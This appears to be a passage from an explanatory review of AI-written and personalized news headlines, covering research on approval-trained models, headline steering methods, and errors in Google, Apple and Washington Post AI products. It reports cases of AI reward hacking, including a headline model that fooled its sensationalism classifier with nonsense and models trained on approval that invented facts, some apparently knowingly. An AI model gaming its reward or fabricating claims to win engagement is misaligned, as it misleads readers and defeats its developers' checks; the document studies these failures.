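Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, studied stated preferences, such as a liking for concise answers or practical examples. They repeated questions that a model had answered correctly, this time adding a relevant preference. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B got 5% of them wrong, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, got 26% wrong. Adding irrelevant preferences as well made little difference to correctness for most models. Together with Sun and colleagues' results, this suggests that information related to the subject may harm accuracy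 more than irrelevant information does. If so, FPG's relevance weighting removes the less harmful part of a reader's history.

Both teams propose remedies that could apply to headlines. Sun and colleagues measure how a user's history shifts the model's internal numbers, and subtract that shift when a detector finds that it puts factual accuracy at risk. SCAPE does almost the reverse when it adds the user vector. In one test with a Llama model, subtracting the shift raised the share of factual questions answered correctly from 17% to 81%. The share fell from 47% to 38% for questions that required the history, so the correction also removed some useful personalization.

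Okite and colleagues have one model answer without seeing the user's preference and another adapt the answer to it. For Llama-3-70B, this cut the share of wrong or poorly adapted answers from 9.0% to 6.5%. A newspaper could similarly write a faithful headline first and then allow only changes of emphasis that the article supports.

### A test on live readers

None of the PENS, PNG, FPG, SCAPE or PHG-DIF results discussed above came from readers using a live feed. The Chinese technology company Baidu has tested a system on a live feed of articles and short videos that has about 100 million daily users (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*).

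A language model trained partly on predicted clicks writes several headlines for each item. At first, the software tries them on users and drops the ones that do badly. Once it has enough data, another model predicts which headline a particular person will click, based on their recent interests, age, gender, education and estimated spending level.

In an A/B test against the original headlines, the system raised the click-through rate by 2.57% and reading time by 0.87%, both in relative terms. Matching headlines to individuals seems to account for little of the gain in clicks. A version that wrote the same kind of varied headlines, but selected them with a simpler method based on past results, raised the click-through rate by 2.28%. The personal selection model accounts for the remaining 0.29 points, about a ninth of the total. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, so that difference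 is uncertain.

They take the longer reading time as a sign that the headlines weren't clickbait. This is some reassurance, but clicks rose by more than reading time did. If the 0.87% refers to each user's total time, people spent slightly less time per click. Perhaps more of the clicks were disappointing, or the new headlines attracted people who were only mildly interested. Reading time doesn't measure whether the headlines were faithful to the articles, and neither does anything else in the live results.

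The company did measure faithfulness in offline tests, by scoring whether the content supports the headline. The full system scored 80.17. When Chen and colleagues removed the reward for faithful and safe headlines, the score fell to 47.32, while the predicted click score rose about 12%, from 11.38 to 12.79. Without the reward, the model learned to raise predicted clicks by writing unsupported headlines. The experiment used predicted rather than real clicks, but it measures the trade-off more directly than the Upworthy archive can, because it scores the same system's headlines for both appeal and faithfulness.

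A score of 80.17 is an improvement on 47.32, but Chen and colleagues give no score for the original headlines. Without one, we can't tell whether the headlines the 100 million users got were more or less faithful than the originals.

The faithfulness reward also does little to prevent headlines that withhold information. Chen and colleagues write that one advantage of using data such as education is that the selection model can learn when a group of users prefers "curiosity-driven titles over informative ones". With such a system, one group in Harwick might read that the pool will shut for eight months, while another reads only that engineers looked at the roof.

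## Language models trained on audience approval

A developer can tune a language model to an audience by having it write several versions of a text, letting readers choose between them, and training it to write more like the chosen versions. The readers can be real people, software that predicts clicks, or language models simulating readers. If they see only the headline or post, they can't tell whether it matches the article, so a false version that they choose counts as a success.

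### An early attempt with a sensationalism score

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a program to write sensational Chinese headlines by reinforcement learning, using a classifier instead of readers to score its headlines. They collected about 170,000 heavily commented headlines from the site Tencent News and a similar number from an ordinary summarization program, then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart. It agreed with human judges on 65% of 100 headlines, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

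The program then earned a reward for headlines that the classifier rated as sensational, and it learned to fool the classifier. "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction" makes no more sense in Chinese than in English, but it scored 0.99996 out of 1. Xu and colleagues fixed this by mixing the reward with ordinary training on headlines written by people:

L = (1 − s) × L(reward) + s × L(imitation)

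Here L is the quantity that training minimizes, and s is the sensationalism score of the human headline. The program learns mostly by imitating that headline if it is sensational, and mostly by maximizing the reward if it is dull.

Human judges called the resulting headlines sensational 60.8% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the summarization program's headlines and 57.8% for the originals. For an article about a camera fault, the trained program added "In Serious Trouble!" to an otherwise plain headline. For one about the businessman Chen Guangbiao and the ice bucket challenge, the summarization program wrote that he admitted cheating, while the trained program wrote that he responded to the accusation by offering a million yuan if anyone could do better. At least one of these headlines seems to misstate his reply, but the scores don't show which, because the judges rated only whether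 headlines were sensational and fluent.

### How "Moloch's Bargain" trained on votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated readers instead of a classifier. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts about the news. The title refers to an essay about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value. Here, that is alignment, the models' tendency to behave as their developers and the public would want.

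For the news task, a model received one of 1,024 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, with instructions to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". It wrote out some reasoning and then a post, and did this twice for each article.

GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers to compare the two posts, using short biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each simulated reader saw the posts but not the article, wrote some thoughts, and chose the post they would "like".

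El and Zou tried two ways of training on the results. The simpler one, rejection fine-tuning, discards the losing post and trains the model to reproduce the winner along with the reasoning that led to it. If w is the winning output and a is the article, training minimizes

L = −log P(w | a)

which makes the winner more probable the next time the model gets a similar article. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the readers thought of the two posts, m₁ and m₂:

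L = −log P(w | a) − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

where tᵢ is the i-th reader's comments. A vote shows only which post won, while the comments may show which parts of it the readers liked.

Suppose one post correctly says Harwick pool will shut for eight months, the other falsely says eighteen, and 13 of the 20 readers choose the false one because it sounds more serious. Both methods would then train the model to write the false post. The only protection is the instruction to stay faithful, which the training doesn't enforce.

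Each training run took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor. When El and Zou tried the method on GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data as unsafe but accepted their sales and social media data.

### What happened to the facts

El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version on another 1,024 articles. In their summary, they report a "7.5% engagement boost" on social media. Simulated readers preferred the trained Qwen model's post 57.5% of the time, so the boost is the 7.5 percentage points above an even split, not a 7.5% increase in likes or clicks.

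To measure disinformation, they asked GPT-4o whether each post contained numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the article. This is a narrow test of faithfulness. "Harwick pool to close for good after roof collapse" would pass whether or not the article supported it, because it contains no numbers. A post that correctly added up the dead and injured might fail because the total wasn't in the article.

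El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country. The table gives the news results for both audiences.

| Model | Simulated readers | Training | Wins against untrained model | Unsupported numbers, before | Unsupported numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | Winners | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
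| Qwen | Biographies | Winners and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Biographies | Winners | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Biographies | Winners and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen | Demographics | Winners | 52.4% | 2.70% | 2.38% |
| Qwen | Demographics | Winners and comments | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Demographics | Winners | 55.1% | 5.86% | 4.39% |
| Llama | Demographics | Winners and comments | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

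The most quoted result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the second row. It means that about 49 of 1,024 posts contained unsupported numbers, up from about 17. That increase is too large to explain by chance variation in the posts the model wrote. But while all eight trained models won more often than their untrained versions, only three, all Qwen models, added more unsupported numbers. Llama became more popular while adding fewer, although even its lowest rate with the biographical readers was higher than Qwen's highest.

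The "before" columns also show that these percentages are unstable. Qwen had not yet been trained on either audience, but its rate was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other. Untrained Llama's rates were 7.78% and 5.86%, a gap about as large as most of its supposed improvements. Qwen's trained rate of 4.79% is a 189% increase from 1.66% but a 77% increase from 2.70%.

The judge's mistakes add further uncertainty. El and Zou compared its verdicts with human labels on 20 of the posts, and the two agreed on 18. One error in ten is large compared with fault rates of 2% to 8%, though it would be acceptable for a more common fault.

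Training for votes could lead to more errors if readers prefer posts with specific details, because a model that includes more numbers has more chances to get one wrong. A set of posts about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, fits this explanation. The article reported at least 78 deaths. Before this training, the model (Qwen or Llama; the example doesn't specify which) gave no figure. After training on winners, it correctly wrote "at least 78", and after training on comments as well, it wrote 80. The test counts how many posts contain an unsupported number, so it can't show whether errors rise for this reason or because the model becomes more likely to invent things.

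The results were more consistent in the other two tasks. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased for both models, with both audiences and both training methods.

### Whether the simulated readers resemble real ones

Human raters checked the gain in approval only for sales pitches. El and Zou showed people recruited online 49 pairs of product descriptions, written by Llama before and after training. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 520 of the remaining 925 choices (56.2%) favoured the trained model. The simulated customers had favoured it 55.9% of the time. This close match is weak evidence about news, because a shopper may have no idea what a watch case is made of, whereas someone who has followed a bombing may notice a wrong death toll. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications.

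Another concern is that a language model may favour posts written in its own style, so a model trained to write posts that GPT-4o-mini favours could partly be learning to write like GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou raise this possibility too.

Giving a simulated reader a persona can also make it worse at predicting human behaviour. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten demographic personas with a prompt that described only a generic reader. Each approach produced 30 scores for every headline in 190 Upworthy tests with clear winners. With GPT-4.1, the panel picked the winning headline 42.0% of the time and the generic reader 61.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 39.1% and 54.8%. The generic reader's lead remained after Maiorano removed tests from the months when Upworthy's randomization was faulty. The study concerned clicks on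 headlines rather than likes on posts, and its personas differed from El and Zou's, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that 20 personas represent an audience.

A model trained on the approval of a simulated audience also learns that audience's mistakes. Jung and An's simulated audience, an untrained Qwen model, wrongly favoured question headlines. They suggest that a model trained on real clicks could supply the reward instead, though they haven't tested this. It might produce headlines that real readers like better, but it would not improve faithfulness.

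### Follow-up research in 2026

The closest follow-up so far studies persuasion in general rather than repeating the news task. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had language models play prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another model played a juror and reported, after each of three exchanges, how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify than they would be in an open debate.

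With an initially sceptical juror, Qwen3-8B raised the probability of conviction by 0.37 before training and by 0.86 after it. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabrication also increased when Wei and colleagues tested the trained models on tasks outside their training, such as persuading someone to view a house.

Cases tended to end with a higher probability of conviction when the prosecutor used logical argument, and also when it used false information. The reward didn't distinguish between the two, so training strengthened whichever successful habits were easiest for the model to learn. Some fabrications seemed deliberate, because the model identified the claim as unsupported when asked about it separately. It failed to identify others, and these failures became more common as training went on.

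*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) builds on El and Zou's work. It examines how 12 models behave in competition without being trained to win, so it isn't a replication either. The Llama results remain unexplained because Wei and colleagues trained only Qwen models.

There is now good evidence that training a model for approval alone can make it less faithful, even when its instructions forbid this. In Baidu's offline test, removing the faithfulness reward also produced far more unsupported headlines. But the Llama results suggest that this loss of faithfulness is not inevitable, and none of these experiments measured how real readers responded to less faithful news posts.

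### Steering a headline word by word

Developers can also try to limit clickbait without retraining the language model that writes the headlines. The rewriting system that Aperstein and colleagues introduced in March 2026 uses a method called FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation. While the language model writes, two smaller guide models assess each possible next word. One estimates how strongly the headline would show chosen features, such as emotional framing or a question, and the other estimates the probability that it would be clickbait. In simplified notation, the score for a word w is

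score(w) = log P(w) + λ₁ × E(w) − λ₂ × C(w)

P(w) is the probability that the language model itself gives the word. E(w) is the engagement score, which adds the features the developer wants and subtracts those to avoid. C(w) is the clickbait score, between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much influence each guide has.

Suppose a headline so far reads "Harwick pool", and the language model gives "to" a probability of 60% and "horror" 40%. "To" has an engagement score of 0.2 and a clickbait score of 0.1, while "horror" has scores of 0.8 and 0.9. These probabilities and scores are invented. With the engagement weight λ₁ at 0.5 and no clickbait penalty, the chance of "horror" rises to 47%. Keeping λ₁ at 0.5 and setting the clickbait penalty λ₂ to 1 lowers it to 29%. Aperstein and colleagues used both settings.

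The penalty makes "horror" less likely without ruling it out. With λ₂ at 1, it can reduce the odds of one word against another by a factor of at most 2.7. If the language model had given "horror" a 90% chance, the largest possible penalty would still leave it at 77%, assuming equal engagement scores. The penalty applies again at each later word. A developer can also raise λ₂, but the headline may then become as dull as the original.

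Aperstein and colleagues trained the guides on artificial clickbait, which they made by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite neutral Reuters headlines using up to three clickbait tactics each. For example, "The White House budget chief expects delay in hitting debt limit" became "The White House budget chief reveals shocking delay in debt limit". They also trained the guides on the beginnings of headlines, since FUDGE scores text before it is finished.

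On new headlines made in the same way, the clickbait guide had an AUC above 0.99, meaning it almost always rated a clickbait headline higher than a neutral one. But the neutral headlines all came from one news agency and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the clickbait, so the guide could have scored well by detecting phrases that GPT-4o-mini often uses. It might do much worse on clickbait written by people.

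The only evidence about the rewritten headlines themselves is five examples. Aperstein and colleagues describe the versions with the penalty as more restrained and informative, but several are neither. The original headline "Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says" became "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" without the penalty and "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" with it. The version with the penalty raises the issue of cost but omits the $450 million figure. Another original headline reported that the footballer Harry Kane had broken a personal record and that Dortmund had lost. The version with the penalty left out both facts and became a question about whether his "Unstoppable Form" could "Breed a New Era of Success".

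Aperstein and colleagues don't report human ratings, click rates or a faithfulness score for the rewrites, and they list human judgments and real engagement data as future work. The method lets editors adjust style easily, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes headlines both more appealing and less misleading.

### A penalty or a hard check

A penalty for unfaithfulness lets appeal compensate for falsehood. Suppose a system ranks finished headlines by predicted clicks per 1,000 showings, minus a penalty λ multiplied by the estimated probability u that the article doesn't support the headline:

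score = clicks − λ × u

The faithful headline, "Harwick pool to shut for eight months after engineers find rust in roof", has a predicted 21 clicks and a u of 0.05. The false headline, "Harwick pool to close for good after roof collapse", has a predicted 30 clicks and a u of 0.6. The faithful headline scores higher only if λ is above 9 ÷ 0.55, or about 16. If the false headline were predicted to get 60 clicks, λ would have to be above about 71. Whatever value of λ the developer chooses, a false headline can still score higher if its predicted clicks are high enough.

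A hard check would reject every headline with a u above some limit, say 0.2, and choose the most appealing of the rest. It would reject the false headline whether that headline could attract 30 clicks or 600. But it would also reject some good headlines, such as the one about school swimming lessons if the checker never reached the end of the article. If every candidate failed, the newspaper would need a fallback, such as the editor's own headline.

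FUDGE can't easily apply a hard faithfulness check at each word, because an unfinished headline may not yet make a claim. "Harwick pool to close for" could end truthfully with "eight months" or falsely with "good". The check has to wait until the headline is complete, or at least until it contains a claim that can be checked against the article.

Even a hard check lets through the false headlines that the software or person doing the checking misses. If a checker misses one false headline in ten, and a system submits 20 different false headlines, two will get through on average. The system will then choose between them by appeal. Training a model against the same checker makes this worse, because the model can learn what the checker overlooks, as Xu and colleagues' program did with its nonsense headline. A separate checker that played no part in the training would be safer for the final decision.

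When a model is trained on readers' votes, a developer could remove unfaithful posts before the readers vote. For the Quetta article, simple software could detect that the number 80 wasn't in the text and exclude that post, so the model would never learn from it. El and Zou propose using such tests during training, but warn that no single test can detect every kind of misbehaviour. A check for numbers would miss the invented roof collapse.

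Penalties are still useful in training, where the aim is to make bad outputs rarer. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by penalizing misconduct, giving the model guidance on acceptable tactics, and showing it a few honest examples to imitate. Making the model better at detecting fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

A publisher needs both a faithfulness check, for false headlines that sound like ordinary news, and a clickbait guide, for true headlines that leave out the main point.

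## AI-written headlines and summaries in news products

Google, Apple and *The Washington Post* have all shown the public AI-written headlines or news summaries, and in each case journalists soon found false statements in them.

### Google's four-word titles

Google Discover is the personalized feed that many Android users see when they swipe right from the home screen. In late 2025, Sean Hollister, an editor at the technology site The Verge, noticed headlines in his feed that the publishers hadn't written. He reported in *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* (2025) that Google was testing AI-generated titles of about four words.

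Some of the titles were accurate but dull. "Origami model wins prize" replaced a headline about a 14-year-old whose origami could hold 10,000 times its own weight. Others were false. The technology site Ars Technica had written that Valve's Steam Machine, a forthcoming gaming computer, looked like a console, "but don't expect it to be priced like one". Google's title was "Steam Machine price revealed", though Valve had not announced a price. 9to5Google had told readers not to expect much from a faster wireless charger. Google titled the article "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which 9to5Google called "simply false". When one German retailer sold more AMD graphics cards than Nvidia ones in a single week, Google titled the story "AMD GPU tops Nvidia".

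heise online's *Clickbait directly from Google* suggests that Google's main goal was to shorten headlines at all costs. That explains some of the errors. "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" lost its point when it became "Microsoft developers using AI", and the AMD title had no room for the retailer. But "Steam Machine price discussed" is also four words long, and it would have been true. The model got the verb wrong as well, perhaps because it was weak or because Google gave it too little of the article. An outsider can't tell which.

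A Google spokesperson called the test "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users" and said the design "changes the placement of existing headlines". The second claim doesn't fit the examples, since Ars Technica had not written that the price was revealed.

Readers had little chance of spotting the change, because the publisher's name appeared beside the title and the notice "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" appeared only if they tapped "See more". Even then, the notice didn't specify which part was generated. One title, for a story about child characters in the video game *Baldur's Gate 3*, was "BG3 players exploit children". PC Gamer, which had published the story, responded with *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours*, in which the writer asked readers not to blame him for the clickbait.

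### From experiment to feature

Google seemed to drop the AI headlines at first. The Verge's *Google’s AI news bot is still confused* reports that the original headlines had returned, although some AI summaries were linked to the wrong stories. In January 2026, Google told The Verge that the AI titles were a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". A spokesperson said each title covered a topic reported by several sites and was "not a rewrite of an individual article headline".

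On a phone, a "trending topic" card looks much like an ordinary story, according to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026). The card shows the icons of up to three publishers, with a label such as "Android Authority +11", and lacks the usual Follow button. Tapping the picture, which comes from the first publisher listed, opens that publisher's article, but tapping the title opens an AI summary.

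Combining several reports can cause errors that shortening a single report doesn't. *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026) describes a card titled "US reverses foreign drone ban" that linked to a PCMag article saying this was untrue. The US Commerce Department had dropped its own proposed restrictions, but only because another agency's ban made them redundant. PCMag also warned that other outlets had published misleading headlines about the decision.

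The false title may have come from those headlines. If Google's software combined several reports and most were wrong, it could have produced a false title that matched most of its sources and attached it to the one article that corrected the mistake. This is a guess, but it fits Google's account of how it makes the titles.

Other cards paired a summary with the wrong article. One introduced 3D technology from a company called Leia but linked to a story about a different company. This error can happen even if the summary is perfect. The software also presented old news as new. In January 2026 it announced the arrival of a handheld games console that had gone on sale in 2024.

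These examples don't show how often the titles were wrong, because Hollister picked out bad ones from his own phone. The Verge also discloses that its parent company is suing Google over its advertising business. Hollister reported that by January Google had relaxed the four-word limit and he was seeing fewer egregious examples.

It is also unclear whether Google tuned the titles for engagement. The company's statement didn't explain how it measured user satisfaction. If it used clicks, "Steam Machine price revealed" could have scored very well. But many of the titles are too dull for software designed to win clicks. For example, an article about monitors that display sharper text and more accurate colours became "New OLED Gaming Monitors Debut". Shortening and combining explain more of the known errors than engagement does.

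Personalization may have had nothing to do with them either. Google (2026) confirmed in February that Discover selects content based on people's preferred creators and sources, but nothing in Google's statements indicates that the wording of a title also depends on the reader. Outsiders could compare the titles that people with different histories get for the same topic, but any differences might come from an A/B test or from Google updating the title between visits.

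### Google's rules for publishers

Google's Discover policy bars previews like "Steam Machine price revealed", which promises a price that the article doesn't give. Google may remove content that breaks the policy, and can exclude a site from Discover for repeated or egregious violations. PC Gamer complained that Google particularly insisted that publishers not use "release date revealed" in headlines for articles that gave no release date.

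The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* accuses Google of breaking its own rules. The rules are for publishers, so they may not apply to titles Google writes. But a reader who taps the card to find out the price is equally misled whoever wrote the title.

Google took a stricter stance on publishers' clickbait soon after defending the AI titles. On 5 February 2026 it released an update for English-language users in the United States that was meant to reduce sensational content and clickbait in Discover, and it revised its advice to publishers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update*, the old advice mentioned clickbait only in a line about page titles, while the new advice separately tells publishers to avoid "clickbait and similar tactics to artificially inflate engagement". In October, Google told sites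 to fact-check AI-generated content, including titles, by hand before publishing it (Southern, 2026, *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*).

Rewriting could help readers when the publisher's headline is itself misleading. In January, Hollister saw a Screen Rant headline in Discover about a free download of the game *Star Wars Outlaws*, available for less than 24 hours. The article was about a competition to win a single copy, open only to people in the UK. "One free copy of Star Wars Outlaws" would have been shorter and much more honest, but Google left the original unchanged.

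### The test in Search

In March 2026, The Verge's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines* reported that Google was also testing AI titles in ordinary search results. The headline of one AI tool review ended "it didn't help me cheat on anything". Google cut it to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which removed the verdict and made the article sound like an endorsement. Another article's headline joked that the way Microsoft was renaming its Copilot products was typical of the company. Google's title for it was "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again".

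Google told The Verge that it wanted to match titles better to people's searches and to help in "facilitating engagement with web content". This explains the first example fairly well. Someone who searches for the tool's slogan, "cheat on everything", gets a title that closely matches the search but leaves out the reviewer's conclusion. The wording in this test may therefore have depended on the search, but Google didn't say it depended on the person's history.

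The second example is disputed. In a statement quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), Google said a language model had generated the title from text on the article page. But Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* reports that the article never used that phrasing. Both accounts can be true if the model reworded the article's text.

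Pixel Envy's *In a 'Test', Google Is Automatically Rewriting News Headlines* questions whether any of this was new, since Google has altered titles in search results for years. One analysis of more than 80,000 pages found that Google had changed 61% of the titles that sites supplied, and a later one found 76%. However, Search Engine Journal notes that the older system took replacement titles from text already on the page or in links to it. That system could pick an unsuitable phrase, but it was much less likely to produce a claim that nobody had written.

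None of the rewritten search titles carried a label, and publishers had no way to opt out. It is unclear how many people saw them. On 22 March, heise online searched from Germany for two of the affected articles and found the original headlines (*Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI*, 2026).

Google told The Verge that it wouldn't use generative AI to write the headlines if it launched anything based on the test. In April it told the Columbia Journalism Review that it had no plans to roll the feature out, though it would run similar experiments. Publishers had some reason to be sceptical, because Google had turned its Discover experiment into a feature in less than two months.

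### Discover in late 2026

Google has since tested more AI-written text in Discover. In September 2026, *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) reported a test of a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview of a topic instead of the publisher's page. The overview can include links to the original reporting. In October, job listings described teams that would generate and recommend AI content for Discover, according to *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026).

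Southern (2026), in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About*, describes an internal Google plan for a feed that could catch people up on events no one has covered. There would be no article to compare a title with, so a faithfulness check would have to use whatever other material Google had.

The wording could also become personal. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent*, quotes a Business Insider report on what appears to be the same document, which sets out plans for 2027 and beyond. According to the document, Google intends to tune Search to "people's individual needs and context", which is impossible "without knowing you extremely well". These plans are for Search in general and don't show that Google already tailors news headlines to individuals.

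*Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google now also filters the Discover feed using signals that Search uses against "AI slop", or low-quality AI content. This filtering doesn't prevent errors that Google's own software adds when it summarizes the remaining pages.

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give British publishers "effective controls" over how its generative AI uses their search content, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The trade site CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reports that the opt-out covers Discover, that using it won't affect a site's search ranking, and that Google has nine months to comply. The opt-out could keep a publisher's article out of an AI summary, but it wouldn't stop Google from writing a false title about the same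 event from other publishers' reports.

The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to explain how it monitors the accuracy of attribution, how it approaches factuality, and how publishers can report a wrong or missing attribution. Google must provide click-through rates for its AI search features too, but only as totals for whole features. A publisher couldn't tell from these totals whether a particular false title had attracted more readers than its own headline.

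Publishers can't easily leave Discover over a few bad headlines. It accounts for two-thirds of the traffic Google sends to leading British and American publishers, according to Ponsford (2026) in *Google now prioritising Youtube and X over publishers on Discover*.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple had a similar problem a year before Google. Its Apple Intelligence software condensed several notifications from an app into a few words on the iPhone's lock screen. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary of its news alerts that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the summary correctly described two other stories, about Syria and South Korea.

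Shortening seems to have caused another error. In November 2024 a summary of *New York Times* alerts included "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In January 2025 a summary of a BBC alert named Luke Littler as the world darts champion hours before he played in the final. He won that evening, which made the summary accurate, but it had still misrepresented the alert.

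Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. In mid-January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of its iPhone software, and put the remaining summaries in italics. It brought news summaries back as an option in September 2025, with a warning that they might change the meaning of the original headline.

A weak model probably contributed to these mistakes. Apple designed its summaries to run on the phone, using a model with about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. There is no sign that Apple tuned the wording for clicks or adapted it to a reader's interests. The mix of alerts was personal only in that it depended on which apps someone had installed. The summaries carried a small icon, but they also carried the BBC's name, and the BBC complained largely about damage to trust in its journalism.

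### The Washington Post's personalized podcasts

In December 2025, *The Washington Post* launched Your Personal Podcast, an AI-generated audio briefing in its app. Listeners could choose the topics, length and pair of artificial hosts. The podcast summarized the newspaper's own reporting, so the *Post* had the original articles and editors who could check the results. The newspaper told NPR that one language model turned each article into a script and a second checked the script for accuracy.

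Within days, the news site Semafor reported that staff had found invented and misattributed quotes. Some scripts also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Semafor then obtained the results of three rounds of internal tests from before the launch, in which between 68% and 84% of the scripts had failed to meet the *Post*'s standards for publication. The newspaper released the podcasts anyway, as an experimental product.

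A script could fail without containing a false statement, so these percentages aren't factual error rates. They still show that the *Post* knew of widespread problems before the launch and that a second model's checks didn't prevent them.

The reported mistakes are typical of what can go wrong when a model turns an article into a conversation, and personalization isn't an obvious cause. Listeners' choices affected which stories they heard and how long the briefing was, but nothing in Semafor's reports suggests that the system changed a quote to suit a listener or keep people listening. Listeners knew that AI had produced the podcast, and the newspaper whose name was on it was also responsible for the errors.

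### How often AI news summaries are wrong

The broadest test covers AI assistants' answers to questions about the news rather than headlines. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%.

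The graders knew the stories well, which helped them catch mistakes, but they may have been strict about how a technology company's product used their own employers' work. The answers date from mid-2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

Two studies from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, *The New York Times* found that one answer in ten was incorrect. Another analysis found that the cited sources didn't support one claim in nine (described in Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*). This second figure measures faithfulness to the sources rather than accuracy.

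The second figure also counts claims instead of whole answers. If an answer made six claims, each with an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, it would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. A headline usually makes only one or two claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong, but it also has less room for the details that would make a claim true.

None of these rates applies directly to Discover's titles or Apple's notifications. Measuring those would require taking a random sample and comparing each line with the articles or alerts behind it. Google could do this easily for Discover. Outsiders would need volunteers to record what appears on their phones, because a title can change or vanish before anyone checks it.

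## How competition for clicks changes what publishers produce

A publisher that loses readers to a rival's exaggerated headline can exaggerate too or produce a better story. Engagement-based ranking rewards both. Researchers have modelled how publishers choose between the two and measured what publishers did when a platform changed its ranking.

### A contest between quality and gaming

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models publishing as a contest. Each publisher makes one item and chooses its levels of quality, q, and gaming, g, both of which can be high. Quality is effort that benefits readers, such as checking facts. Gaming is anything that raises engagement but makes the item worse for readers, such as a clickbait headline or needless outrage.

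In the paper's simplest example, three functions describe an item:

cost = q + γg

engagement = q + g

reader's benefit = α + q − g/t

Here γ (at least 0 and less than 1) is the cost of a unit of gaming, α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and t is the reader's tolerance for gaming. A unit of gaming adds as much engagement as a unit of quality but costs less. The general model allows other formulas, as long as raising engagement through gaming still costs less than raising it through quality.

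The publishers first choose what to produce. When a reader arrives, the platform excludes any item that would leave this reader worse off than reading nothing, then shows the remaining item with the highest engagement score. That item's publisher wins a fixed prize, which could represent advertising revenue, and the others still pay for what they produced.

Suppose γ is 0.2, α and t are both 1, and the prize is worth 2 (these numbers are illustrative and not from the paper). The cost is then q + 0.2g and the reader's benefit is 1 + q − g. A publisher that wants an engagement score of 3 could get it from quality alone, but that would cost 3, more than the prize. Gaming alone would cost only 0.6, but the reader's benefit would be −2 and the reader would go elsewhere. The lowest-cost combination that keeps the reader is q = 1 and g = 2, which costs 1.4 and gives the reader a benefit of zero.

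Up to a score of 1, the publisher needs no quality, because the reader tolerates one unit of gaming. Above 1, each extra unit of gaming requires an extra unit of quality to keep the reader, so the items with the most gaming also have the highest quality. A Harwick newspaper that pays someone to study the engineers' report can keep its readers with a more alarming headline than one that copies the council's press release can.

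Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and gaming rise together whenever all readers are alike and gaming takes effort or money. If readers differ in their tolerance for gaming, the proof covers only items aimed at the same group of readers.

### How the ranking rules compare

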